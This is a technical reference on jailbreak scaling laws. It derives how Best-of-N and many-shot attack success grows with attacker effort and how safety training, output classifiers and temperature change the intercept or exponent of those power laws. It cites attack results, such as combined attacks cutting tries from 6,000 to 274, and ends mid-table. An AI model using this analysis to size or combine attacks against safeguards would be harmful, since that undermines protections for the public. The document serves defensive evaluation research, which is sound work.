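# Jailbreak defenses and attacker effort: shifting the intercept or changing the exponent of attack-success power laws

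## Power laws of attack success and their two parameters

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developer has tried to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon or a fraud. The main safeguard is safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. This makes refusal very likely but not certain, because models choose their words partly at random and trivial changes to a prompt's spelling or layout slightly shift the odds. A single attempt is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker can get by automating many attempts.

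Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observe that most safety benchmarks try each request only once or a few times, although attackers can automate thousands of tries. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, put 159 harmful requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked once, without alterations, the model complied with one of them (0.6%). When the researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, an attack they named Best-of-N, they got harmful answers to 78% of the requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 tries per request cost $9 and got harmful answers to half of the requests.

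An attacker can also put more effort into a single prompt. In a many-shot attack, the attacker's question follows a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. Each made-up exchange is a "shot". According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post for general readers, a model will probably still refuse after a handful of shots, but a very large number can override its safety training. The paper behind the post, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, tested up to 256 shots, mostly on the older Claude 2.0. The rate of harmful answers to requests involving deception rose from 0.4% after one shot to 73% after 205.

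In both attacks, the measured growth is close to a power law, in which multiplying the effort by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor. A power law has two parameters, an intercept and an exponent, and a defense can change either.

### Success and failure over N attempts

Take a fixed set of harmful requests, a benchmark. The attacker has an attempt budget of N tries at each request and stops at the first harmful answer. The attack success rate, ASR(N), is the share of requests for which at least one of the N tries got a harmful answer. The failure rate is the remainder:

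F(N) = 1 − ASR(N)

If an attacker tries each of 200 requests up to 1,000 times and the model complies at least once on 150 of them, ASR(1,000) is 75% and F(1,000) is 25%. N is the number of tries per request, so the whole run may take up to 200,000 tries.

Another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the attacker, target model and judge as a single unit, and they find that the curve's steepness varies considerably across these combinations. It would also change with a different set of requests. Because the exponent always depends on the attack, benchmark and judge as well as the target model, a comparison of two defenses needs to keep those three the same.

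The definition also assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the attacker does not learn from refusals and the provider does not close the account after many suspicious messages. Attacks that refine each prompt based on the last refusal behave differently. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which presents a physics-inspired model of Best-of-N, explicitly excludes them.

If a single try at a request succeeds with probability p, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. A request with p of one in a thousand looks safe in a one-shot test, but 1,000 tries break it 63% of the time and 5,000 tries break it more than 99% of the time. The failure probability for one request therefore decays exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the average failure rate across a benchmark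 declines more slowly because a few requests have p close to zero.

### The line and its two parameters

For large N, Feng and colleagues derive a failure rate of the form

F(N) = A × N^(−b)

with A and b constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log F(N) = log A − b × log N

which is the equation of a straight line. On a chart with log N along the bottom and log F up the side, the points fall on a line that slopes downward. Its height at N = 1, where log N is zero, is log A, the intercept. Its steepness is b, the exponent.

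Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−b), where b is the exponent. This factor is about one half for b = 0.3 and one quarter for b = 0.6. With b = 0, the line is flat and further attempts don't help the attacker. The defender therefore wants a small b and a large A.

The intercept, log A, is the height the line would have if it extended back to N = 1. It does not give the failure rate at one attempt, because the true curve bends away from the line at small N. With A = 2 and b = 0.3, for example, the formula gives an impossible failure rate above 1 for every N below about ten. In the parameter range that Feng and colleagues found typical, the formula's error is below about one percentage point from N = 20 onward.

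One-attempt results can mislead about attacks as well as defenses. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared the random alterations of Best-of-N with another attack, ADV-LLM. The random alterations did worse at one attempt but had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth. A ranking based only on N = 1 would therefore be wrong for any attacker willing to try fifteen times.

Hughes and colleagues fit a slightly different formula, −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b), which uses the negative logarithm of the success rate in place of the failure rate. Feng and colleagues point out that the two agree when success is near certain, since −log(1 − x) is close to x for small x. At a success rate of 90%, the failure rate is 0.100 and the negative logarithm is 0.105. At 50%, they are 0.50 and 0.69, so the fitted exponents differ too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, complied with 41% of requests after 100 tries and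 78% after 10,000. A line through those two points has a steepness of about 0.28 using the negative logarithm and about 0.21 using the failure rate F(N). Neither value is wrong, but comparing exponents from different papers requires checking which quantity each paper plotted.

Researchers disagree about whether the line is straight. Biroli argues that the exponent drifts as N grows. If so, any single value of b describes only a limited range of attempts.

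### The many-shot law

Counting harmful answers works badly when they are very rare, because thousands of samples may contain none. For many-shot attacks Anil and colleagues therefore also measured a probability directly. They took a particular harmful answer, read off the probability that the model assigns to it after n shots, and averaged minus the logarithm of that probability over many questions. This is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, so a lower value is worse for the defender. On all the tasks they used to test the attack, it followed

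NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the height of the line and α its steepness, as A and b do for repeated attempts. A larger exponent is again worse for the defender, because the same number of added shots lowers the NLL faster. K is a plateau that the NLL never falls below, however many shots the attacker supplies. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on log-log axes. If K is positive, the curve starts out like a line and then flattens toward K, so a straight-line fit gives an exponent that seems to shrink as the number of shots grows.

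A positive plateau K is weaker protection than it looks, although Anil and colleagues count a higher K among the things an effective defense could achieve. The NLL concerns one exact wording, and a model that complies freely could phrase a long answer in many ways, each with a small probability. Some plateau is therefore to be expected even without safeguards, and a rise in K helps the defender only if it comes from a higher chance of refusal. For repeated attempts, a plateau would mean that a share of requests never succeeds, however many times the attacker tries. The formula for F(N) has no such term and falls toward zero.

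Equal values of α and b also would not mean that the two attacks improve equally fast, because b governs a share of requests, while α governs the logarithm of a probability.

Anil and colleagues use the word "intercept" slightly inconsistently, writing in the main text that safety training raises it and in a figure caption that the same training lowers it. In both places they mean that harmful answers become less likely at the start of the curve, which appears as a higher line on a chart of either NLL or F(N).

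### What a higher intercept costs the attacker

Suppose a defense multiplies A by some factor c and leaves b alone. This is an intercept shift: the whole line moves up and stays parallel to where it was. To find what it costs the attacker, fix a target failure rate f. Without the defense, the attacker gets there when A × N^(−b) = f, which means

N = (A / f)^(1/b)

With the defense, A becomes cA and the number of attempts needed becomes

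N' = (cA / f)^(1/b) = c^(1/b) × N

The effort multiplier, N'/N, equals c^(1/b). It does not depend on the target f, so the defense multiplies the number of attempts needed by the same factor for any target. With b = 0.3, the starting value in Hughes and colleagues' fitting procedure, doubling A multiplies the attempts needed by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten.

How much raising A increases the number of attempts needed depends heavily on b. Doubling A doubles the attempts if b is 1, quadruples them if b is 0.5, and multiplies them by about a thousand if b is 0.1. This is because raising a nearly flat line on the chart by a small distance moves the point where it crosses a given level far to the right.

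Changing the exponent has a different effect, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. The undefended model has A = 1 and b = 0.3. One defense doubles A, and the other halves b without changing A.

| Attempts per request | Failure rate, no defense | Failure rate, A doubled | Failure rate, b halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 100 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 25% | 35% |
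| 10,000 | 6% | 13% | 25% |

Doubling A moves the undefended column down a row, so the attacker again needs ten times as many attempts to reach a given failure rate. With b halved, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to bring the failure rate down to 50% (100 instead of 10) and a hundred times as many to bring it down to 25% (10,000 instead of 100). Doubling A looks much better than halving b at ten attempts, and the two are level at a hundred. An evaluation that stopped at a hundred attempts would not show which defense would hold up better against 10,000.

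The same algebra covers many-shot attacks, and K makes no difference if the defense leaves it unchanged. Raising C to cC multiplies the shots needed by c^(1/α). Anil and colleagues put this in logarithmic terms, where each unit added to the intercept multiplies the number of shots the attacker needs. They acknowledge that this might be enough for a model that accepts only prompts of limited length. Their 205-shot prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 340 tokens a shot. At that rate, a model that accepts a million tokens has room for about 2,900 shots. A defense that raised the shots needed from 205 to 2,050 would still leave the attack possible on that model, though it would stop the attack on a model limited to 100,000 tokens.

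Attackers can also push the line back down. Anil and colleagues found that combining the many-shot attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept, which shortens the required prompt by the same kind of factor. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot prompting on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cut the tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. This reduction of about 22 times more than cancels the tenfold increase from doubling A.

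### Where the question came from

The concern with exponents began with the many-shot paper, in which Anil and colleagues judged training-based defenses by their effect on the intercept and the exponent. They concluded that higher intercepts with constant exponents "only temporarily delay" the point at which attack prompts start to work. Ideally, they wrote, a defense would bring the exponent close to zero, so that a longer prompt would not help the attacker. Anthropic's post likewise said that training the model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed the jailbreak".

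The many-shot paper was presented as a poster at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, the same month the Best-of-N paper came out. The Best-of-N team announced its results on an online forum, where a reader who had just seen the poster asked how the exponents of the two attacks compared and whether any defense changed the exponent for repeated attempts. John Hughes, first author of the Best-of-N paper, replied with some early evidence and some expectations about three kinds of defense, and wrote that the team planned to study next how the slopes change under each.

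Safety training defends against these attacks by training the model further to refuse, sometimes on examples of the attack itself. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful output. Input and output classifiers are separate models that block prompts and answers they classify as harmful, without changing the model itself.

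## What a defense must do to success rates to shift or tilt the line

Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the power law to the few requests with p close to zero. Those requests also determine which changes to success rates can shift the line and which can tilt it.

### Three requests

An example benchmark has three requests with success rates p of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table gives (1 − p)^N for each request and the average of the three, F(N).

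| Attempts per request | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average, F(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Each request's chance of resisting every attempt drops sharply after roughly 1/p attempts. The average chance falls slowly because these drops happen at different numbers of attempts. If all three requests had the same p as the average (0.037), the average chance of resisting 100 attempts would be only about 2%, compared with 42% here.

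Between 10,000 attempts and the row above, the average itself drops sharply, because the benchmark has no request with p = 0.0001 to keep it up. A power law that continues for many decades of N needs ever harder requests, in numbers that shrink at a steady rate. For b = 0.3, each tenfold drop in p must halve the number of requests below it. In a benchmark of 160 requests, that could mean 80 with p below 0.01, 40 below 0.001, 20 below 0.0001, and so on.

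### The theorem

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this thinning-out is both enough to produce a power law and necessary for one. In symbols, the failure rate for large N is

F(N) ≈ A × N^(−b)

exactly when the density of p across requests, close to p = 0, is

density(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) × p^(b−1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The density measures how concentrated requests are around a given value of p. Its behavior away from zero does not affect the exponent.

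If the density of p is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests with p below a small x is proportional to x^b. After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all requests with p well above 1/N and almost none with p well below it. The survivors are therefore roughly the requests with p below 1/N, and their share is proportional to (1/N)^b, or N^(−b). For any b between 0 and 1, once N is large, the surviving share F(N) is between 89% and 100% of the share of requests with p below 1/N.

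We can also infer the distribution of p near zero by measuring F at every N. If F(N) halves each time N grows tenfold, then half of the requests that survived the smaller budget must have had success rates low enough to survive the larger one too. Only one shape of distribution produces a straight line on log-log axes.

For the reverse direction, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that no request has p exactly zero and that the density is continuous up to zero. Read literally, the second condition excludes every b below 1, because p^(b−1) then grows without limit as p approaches zero. Karamata's Tauberian theorem, an older result, removes this restriction. It links the behavior of a cumulative total to that of an exponentially weighted average, without requiring a density. Hazra (2011), in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, states it for the opposite limits (large values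 and small weights), and the version for small p and large N has the same form. The theorem also allows a slowly varying factor, such as a logarithm, to multiply the power law on both sides.

To check the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the Best-of-N data on 159 requests. The failure measure fell exponentially for each request. Averaged across requests, it followed power laws for the Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models, with exponents for text attacks from 0.26 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 0.49 (GPT-4o mini). The attack broke all 159 requests within its budget only on Meta's Llama 3 8B, which therefore had no tail of very hard requests, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. If success rates have any floor above zero, the average failure rate eventually falls this way too.

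There is less evidence about the tail than the number of attempts suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused about 35 of the 159 requests after 10,000 tries, so we know only that p is small for these 35. Their values of p could continue the power law, stop at a floor, or be zero for some requests.

### The Beta distribution as the standard case

The usual model for p is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters. Its density is proportional to

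p^(b−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

Near p = 0 the second factor is close to 1, so the first parameter is the exponent of the power law. Feng and colleagues give the failure rate at every N:

F(N) = [Γ(b + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(b + β + N)]

For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−b), which leaves A = Γ(b + β) / Γ(β). The exponent depends only on b, while the height A depends on both b and β. They report that common attacks typically give b below 1 and β below 2.

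The average of p is b / (b + β), which is a poor guide to the exponent. A model with b = 0.4 and β = 4 and a model with b = 0.2 and β = 2 both have an average of 9.1%, so one attempt per request gives the same success rate against both. After 1,000 attempts per request the failure rates are 11% and 28%, and after 10,000 they are 4% and 17%. The second model has more requests with high success rates and more with rates near zero, and only the requests near zero determine the failure rate after many attempts.

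A defense can thus greatly reduce the average success rate without changing the exponent, or change the exponent without reducing the average. Whether the exponent changes depends on what the defense does to the left tail, the requests with p near zero. The derivations and worked numbers below are this reference's own unless the text names a source.

### Multiplying every success rate by the same factor

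Suppose a defense multiplies every p by q, a number between 0 and 1. For small p, (1 − qp)^N is close to (1 − p)^(qN), because both are close to e^(−qNp). Averaging over requests gives

F'(N) ≈ F(qN)

where F' is the failure rate with the defense. The attacker with N attempts does as well as an undefended attacker with qN, so the effort multiplier is 1/q. On log-log axes, the curve moves to the right by log(1/q) and keeps its shape. If it was a straight line, its exponent is still b and its intercept constant has risen from A to A × q^(−b).

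With q = 0.1, the three requests above have rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. After 1,000 attempts the average failure rate is 42%, the same as after 100 attempts without the defense.

Biroli derives the same rule differently. If p is written as e^(−E), where E is a "barrier" that differs between requests, multiplying p by a constant adds a constant to E. In Biroli's approximation, changing the average barrier only rescales N, so adding 1 to every barrier means the attacker needs 2.7 times as many attempts. This holds even though the exponent in that model drifts with N.

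A defense can shift the line without reducing the success rate on every request by the same factor. Suppose it multiplies each request's per-attempt success rate p by a factor between 0.001 and 0.1. If F(N) is the original failure rate after N attempts, the new failure rate lies between F(N/10) and F(N/1,000). Both fall as N^(−b), so the exponent is unchanged and the effort multiplier is between 10 and 1,000. A defense lowers the exponent only if its factors approach zero on enough requests to thicken the tail of requests with very small p.

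Defenses that work only on easy requests do even less. For example, training might lower every p above 0.001 to 0.001 and leave lower rates unchanged. One-attempt success may fall by a large factor, and the defense would look excellent in a test with 100 attempts. But after many thousands of attempts, the attacker has broken all the improved requests. Only the same hard requests as before remain unbroken, so the effort multiplier shrinks toward 1 as the attacker's budget grows.

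### Raising success rates to a power

If a defense changes each success rate p to p^g, with g above 1, the requests that were already hard become harder by the largest factor. With g = 2, a request with p = 0.1 becomes ten times harder, one with p = 0.01 a hundred times harder, and one with p = 0.001 a thousand times harder.

If a defense lowers each request's per-attempt success rate from p to p^g, with g > 1, the new rate is below x when p is below x^(1/g). When the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the share with a new rate below x is proportional to x^(b/g), so the exponent falls from b to b/g. A request that took about 1/p attempts to break now takes about (1/p)^g, so an attacker who needed N attempts now needs roughly N^g. With g = 2, 100 attempts become 10,000, and 10,000 become 100 million. The effort multiplier, N^(g−1), grows with N.

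In Biroli's terms, this defense multiplies the barriers by g instead of adding to them, which widens their spread. The spread sets the steepness of the curve, and Biroli concludes that a wide spread makes a model safer at large N and weaker at small N. In Biroli's formula, the success rate is proportional to e^(σ²/2) while successes are still rare, where σ is the spread. Biroli's fitted models fall into two groups, with spreads of about 0.5 and 1.8. At equal average barriers, the wider spread would make early successes about 4.5 times as common. A defense that raises p to a power avoids this increase because it lowers every p, but one that widens the spread while holding the average barrier fixed does not.

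A defense that squares p is harder to build than the formula implies. A provider could sample two answers to each prompt and release one only if neither is a refusal. This would square p if the samples were independent, but both come from the same altered prompt, and an alteration that gets one harmful answer is more likely than average to get another. Against an attacker who varies the prompt, the defense therefore reduces p by less than squaring would.

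Sampling temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Biroli ran attacks at five temperatures on 100 requests and found that temperature acts partly as a power. For one fixed alteration of a request, the success rate at temperature T is the rate at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T, multiplied by a correction for the part of the barrier that temperature does not affect. This rule predicted success at four new temperatures with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than a pure power's.

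Even so, halving the temperature does not lower the exponent against Best-of-N in this model. A Best-of-N attacker draws a new random alteration on each attempt, so p is the average of Biroli's formula over those alterations. That average is proportional to βT / (1 + βT), where β describes how easily alterations help with a given request. The attacker keeps drawing until an alteration happens to face a low barrier, where temperature makes little difference. Halving T reduces the success rate by at most half, whatever β is, so the attacker needs at most twice as many attempts and any power law keeps its exponent.

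### Making some requests impossible

A defense might bring p to exactly zero on a share K of requests. If it does so regardless of how hard those requests were before, the failure rate becomes

F'(N) = K + (1 − K) × F(N)

This curve flattens toward a plateau at K, so the attack success rate never exceeds 1 − K, however many attempts the attacker makes. This is the best outcome a defender can get for those requests, and the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues excludes it by assuming that no p equals zero.

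Over a limited range of N, a plateau is easy to confuse with a smaller exponent. Take A = 1, b = 0.3 and K = 10%. The failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 21%, compared with 13% without the plateau, and the curve's steepness there on log-log axes is 0.16 instead of 0.3. An evaluator who fitted a straight line there would conclude that the defense had roughly halved the exponent, when it had actually made a tenth of the requests unbreakable and left the exponent unchanged for the rest.

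Testing alone also cannot establish that p is zero. If 10,000 attempts at a request all fail, p could still be as high as 0.0003, which would produce that result 5% of the time. In Biroli's experiments, under the stricter criterion for harm, up to 43 of 400 requests (11%) had no successful attack in 10,000 attempts. Biroli treats these requests as having barriers of unknown height, rather than treating the 11% as a plateau, and the resulting curve predicted the measured failure rates well.

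A claim of a true plateau therefore needs a reason why no attempt can work, such as the model never having learned the information. Refusal training does not provide such a reason, because it only makes refusal very likely.

### Adding a separate filter

Many systems use a classifier to filter the model's answers before they reach the user. Suppose that, for a given request, an attempt gets a harmful answer from the model with probability p, and the filter misses a share r of those harmful answers. The attacker's success rate on that request is then p × r. This holds even if attempts that fool the model also tend to fool the filter, because r is measured only on attempts that have already fooled the model. The filter's effect on the exponent depends on how r varies from one request to another.

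Suppose the share of requests with r below x is proportional to x^d, so that d describes the filter's tail as b describes the model's. Suppose also that r is independent of p, so the requests on which the filter is strict are no more or less likely than others to be ones the model usually refuses.

For a given r, the product pr is below x when p is below x/r. The share of requests that meet this condition is proportional to (x/r)^b, which is x^b × r^(−b). Averaging over the filter's miss rates gives x^b times the average of r^(−b). If this average is finite, the exponent stays b and only the height of the line changes.

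The average of r^(−b) over requests is finite only if d is greater than b, because each tenfold drop in r multiplies r^(−b) by 10^b, while the share of requests with such a low r shrinks by a factor of 10^d.

If d is larger than b, the shares shrink fast enough to make the average finite, and the exponent stays at b. If d is smaller than b, the average is infinite, but starting from the filter instead and repeating the same steps with p and r exchanged gives an exponent of d. If d equals b, each tenfold range of r contributes about the same amount, and the number of ranges that count grows with log N, so the failure rate is proportional to N^(−b) × log N.

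The smaller exponent therefore governs at large N. A request can survive because the model rarely complies with it or because the filter rarely misses it, and at large N most surviving requests survive because of whichever of these two rates is more often close to zero.

This step uses standard mathematics. Small values of p and r become large values of 1/p and 1/r, and Breiman's lemma covers products of such quantities. As stated in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017), the lemma requires the two factors to be independent and one to have a finite average when raised to a power slightly above the other's exponent. Here, the average of r^(−b−ε) must be finite for some small ε above zero, which is true whenever d is larger than b. According to *The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix* (2016), when the exponents are equal,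 the product keeps the common exponent. The logarithm changes too slowly to alter it.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a close parallel, repeated attempts at solving problems rather than breaking safeguards. It proves that, for a simple linear model, the failure rate after k tries is the sum of two power laws, and the one with the smaller exponent dominates as k grows. One exponent comes from the intrinsic difficulty of the problems, and the other from the model's remaining errors. More training raises the second exponent until it exceeds the first, which then sets how fast failures decline. The paper also reports the same rise and leveling-off in a small language model trained on between 10 and 6,309 math problems. Training can evidently change an exponent, though here it removes hard problems from the tail, whereas a defender wants to add hard requests to it.

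### Even and uneven filters

The simplest filter misses the same fraction of attempts on every request. Its r is constant, so it multiplies every p by the same factor and can only shift the intercept. The attacker needs 100 times as many attempts if the filter misses 1% of harmful answers, and a million times as many if it misses one in a million, but the exponent remains b. The exponent also remains b if the miss rate varies but never drops below some positive level, though measured classifiers may vary more than that.

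The average miss rate, which a classifier test would normally report, is therefore a poor guide to performance against a large attempt budget. The table compares an even filter with three uneven ones, for a model with b = 0.3. For simplicity, its values assume that the share of requests with p below x is exactly x^0.3, that the share with r below x is exactly x^d, and that the failure rate is the share of requests whose overall success rate is below 1/N.

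| Filter | Average miss rate | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Failure rate at 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% | 1.6% |
| Even | 1% | 50% | 6% |
| Uneven, d = 0.6 | 38% | 24% | 3% |
| Uneven, d = 0.3 | 23% | 39% | 8% |
| Uneven, d = 0.15 | 13% | 58% | 24% |

The filter with d = 0.15 misses thirteen times as many harmful answers as the even one, yet it does better at both budgets, and by a wider margin at the larger one. It is nearly perfect on a substantial minority of requests and poor on many others. Whether a defender would want such a filter depends on which requests it covers well, because a failure rate counts all requests equally and some harms are much worse than others.

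The logarithm can matter in practice, as the row with d = 0.3 shows. The exponents are equal, so the line's slope is unchanged in the limit of many attempts. But at 1,000 attempts the filter has tripled the failure rate, and the effort multiplier is about 160, rising to about 700 at a million attempts. The local exponent at 1,000 attempts is 0.2 instead of 0.3, which an evaluator could easily report as a lasting change of exponent.

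### When the filter and the model find the same requests hard

Independence is a strong assumption. A filter and a model trained on similar examples of harm will probably both be strictest on the most blatant requests. At the extreme, the miss rate follows the model's success rate exactly, with r = p^h for some positive h. The overall success rate is then p^(1+h), so the filter acts like a defense that raises p to a power. In terms of the two exponents, the result is

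b' = (b × d) / (b + d)

which is always smaller than both b and d. Two exponents of 0.3 combine to 0.15 when hardness is fully aligned, but stay at 0.3 (with the logarithm) when it is independent.

These two results are the limits of what a filter can do to the exponent, whatever the relationship between r and p. The product pr is never larger than p or r alone, so the exponent cannot exceed the smaller of b and d. For the lower limit, if pr is below x, then either p is below x^t or r is below x^(1−t), for any t between 0 and 1. If t = d/(b + d), the shares of values below these two thresholds are both proportional to x^(bd/(b + d)), so the exponent cannot be lower than bd/(b + d).

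Alignment makes the defense weaker at low numbers of attempts, because it uses part of the filter's strictness on requests that the model already refuses reliably. With b = d = 0.3, as in the table, the attack failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 35% with a fully aligned filter and 39% with an independent one. At a million attempts, the aligned filter does better, with a failure rate of 13% compared with 8%.

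The following table collects the cases. The effort multipliers leave out constant factors where they grow with N.

| What the defense does | Failure rate at large N | Exponent | Effort multiplier at an undefended budget of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies every p by q | F(qN) | b | 1/q |
| Multiplies p by factors that vary between two positive limits | Between two shifted copies of F | b | Between two constants |
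| Lowers only the higher success rates | F(N) | b | Falls toward 1 |
| Turns p into p^g, with g above 1 | Proportional to N^(−b/g) | b/g | N^(g−1) |
| Sets p to 0 on a share K of requests | K + (1 − K) × F(N) | b above the plateau | No budget brings the failure rate below K |
| Adds an independent filter with d above b | A constant times F(N) | b | Constant |
| Adds an independent filter with d equal to b | Proportional to N^(−b) × log N | b, after a slow drift | Grows as a power of log N |
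| Adds an independent filter with d below b | Proportional to N^(−d) | d | N^(b/d − 1) |
| Adds a filter with fully aligned hardness | Proportional to N^(−bd/(b+d)) | bd/(b + d) | N^(b/d) |

The derivations in this table are original to this report, except for the first row, which also follows from Biroli's model, and the use of Breiman's lemma for independent filters.

### The same changes under the many-shot law

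These rules apply to repeated attempts. Under the many-shot law, NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K, the same change to probabilities affects different parts of the formula.

A defense that multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by q adds log(1/q) to the NLL at every number of shots. This raises the plateau K and leaves C and α unchanged. For example, an output filter that misses 1% of harmful answers regardless of prompt length would add 4.6 to the NLL. A defense that raises every probability to a power g > 1 multiplies the NLL by g, which raises C and K but leaves α unchanged. This second defense lowers the exponent for repeated attempts, but only shifts the intercept when the attacker adds shots.

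To lower α, a defense must become stronger as the prompt gets longer. If K is zero, lowering the exponent from α to α' requires multiplying the NLL by a factor proportional to n^(α − α'), where n is the number of shots. A defense that multiplies the NLL by the same factor at 5 shots and at 500 leaves α unchanged, however large the factor is.

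## Whether a fixed exponent exists and how to measure a change in it

The results above assume that the density of success rates near zero follows a power of p. Three research groups examined the shape of this density in 2026 and reached three different conclusions. The disagreement matters for anyone testing a defense, because if the line bends even without a defense, a change in the intercept alone can look like a change in the exponent.

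### How fast the hard requests run out

The barrier from the previous section, E = −log p, measures a request's difficulty in natural-log units. A request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has E = 6.9, and one that succeeds once in a million has E = 13.8. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are roughly those with E above log N, so each tenfold increase in N raises this cutoff by 2.3. The local exponent at N depends on how quickly the share of requests above the cutoff falls as the cutoff rises.

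Under the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use, moving the cutoff out by 2.3 removes the same share of the remaining requests wherever the cutoff starts, and the exponent converges to b.

Biroli assumes instead that E follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, which makes p log-normal. The tail of a bell curve thins faster the further out it goes, so each step removes a larger share than the one before. The local exponent is approximately

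w / σ² + w / (2 × (1 + w)²)

where w is the solution of w × e^w = σ² × N × e^(−m). The second term never exceeds 1/8. For very large N the first term approaches (log N − m) / σ², so the exponent keeps growing with log N. It grows quickly if all requests are about equally hard (small σ) and slowly if they differ widely.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for a tail that stops. If even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of success, the failure rate for large N is

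F(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to b, and the minimum success rate is 1 − e^(−μ), or approximately μ when μ is small. The local exponent is ν + μN. If μ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary power law.

The table shows how the results differ under these assumptions. The log-normal row uses the values Biroli fitted to a 7-billion-parameter model, and the last row is the plateau from the previous section.

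| Assumption about the hardest requests | Local exponent at 100 attempts | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They thin out steadily (b = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They thin out faster and faster (m = 4.40, σ = 1.76) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| None has p below 0.001 (ν = 0.3) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| A tenth of all requests has p = 0 (b = 0.3 for the rest) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

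The best evidence for a fixed exponent is a forecasting test by Feng and colleagues. They used three attacks, which were Best-of-N, which randomly alters the request; ADV-LLM, a model that writes suffixes to append to it; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites it. They ran each attack against GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and used two classifiers as judges, for twelve combinations in all. In each combination they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and tried to predict the success rate after 1,000.

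Their method multiplies the failure rate measured at 100 attempts by 10^(−b), with b taken from the Beta fit. Its predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses the share of successes in 100 attempts as each request's true p, was off by 12.0 points. It treats every request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it underestimates attack success.

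Feng and colleagues also tested the Beta shape directly. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, two failed and one was borderline. The three that did not pass either had borderline results or had too many requests with observed success rates near 0 or 1. Passing is fairly weak evidence about the exponent, because the test covers the whole distribution and only a few of the 159 requests lie in the far left tail.

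The predictions were also biased, with nine of the twelve too low and only two too high. Feng and colleagues list this bias among the things they have yet to explain. Hughes and colleagues had seen a similar bias when they extended a straight-line fit from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. Their forecasts for text attacks were off by 4.4 points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often. On GPT-4o the measured curve bent slightly downward. A forecast that holds the exponent constant will be too low if the true line gets steeper.

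### A line that steepens

Biroli extended the forecasts much further, from 100 attempts to 10,000. The tests used 400 requests from AdvBench, another public list, on two open models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Two classifiers, IBM's Granite Guardian and the one released with HarmBench, scored the same answers. The table shows the typical factor by which each law's predicted failure rate was wrong, where 1.00 is a perfect prediction.

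| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Straight power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | about 20 |
| 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| 3B, both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 7B, both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The log-normal law did best in every comparison. It also did better when Biroli fitted it to a random half of the 400 requests and predicted the other half. But on the 3B model, the log-normal and Beta laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, which is why the shorter forecasts of Feng and colleagues could succeed. Biroli's fits also used 30,000 answers per request (300 answers to each of 100 alterations), so they don't show how well the log-normal law would forecast from only 100 answers.

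The local exponents show the steepening directly. On the 7B model, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, Biroli measured these values:

| Attempts per request | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
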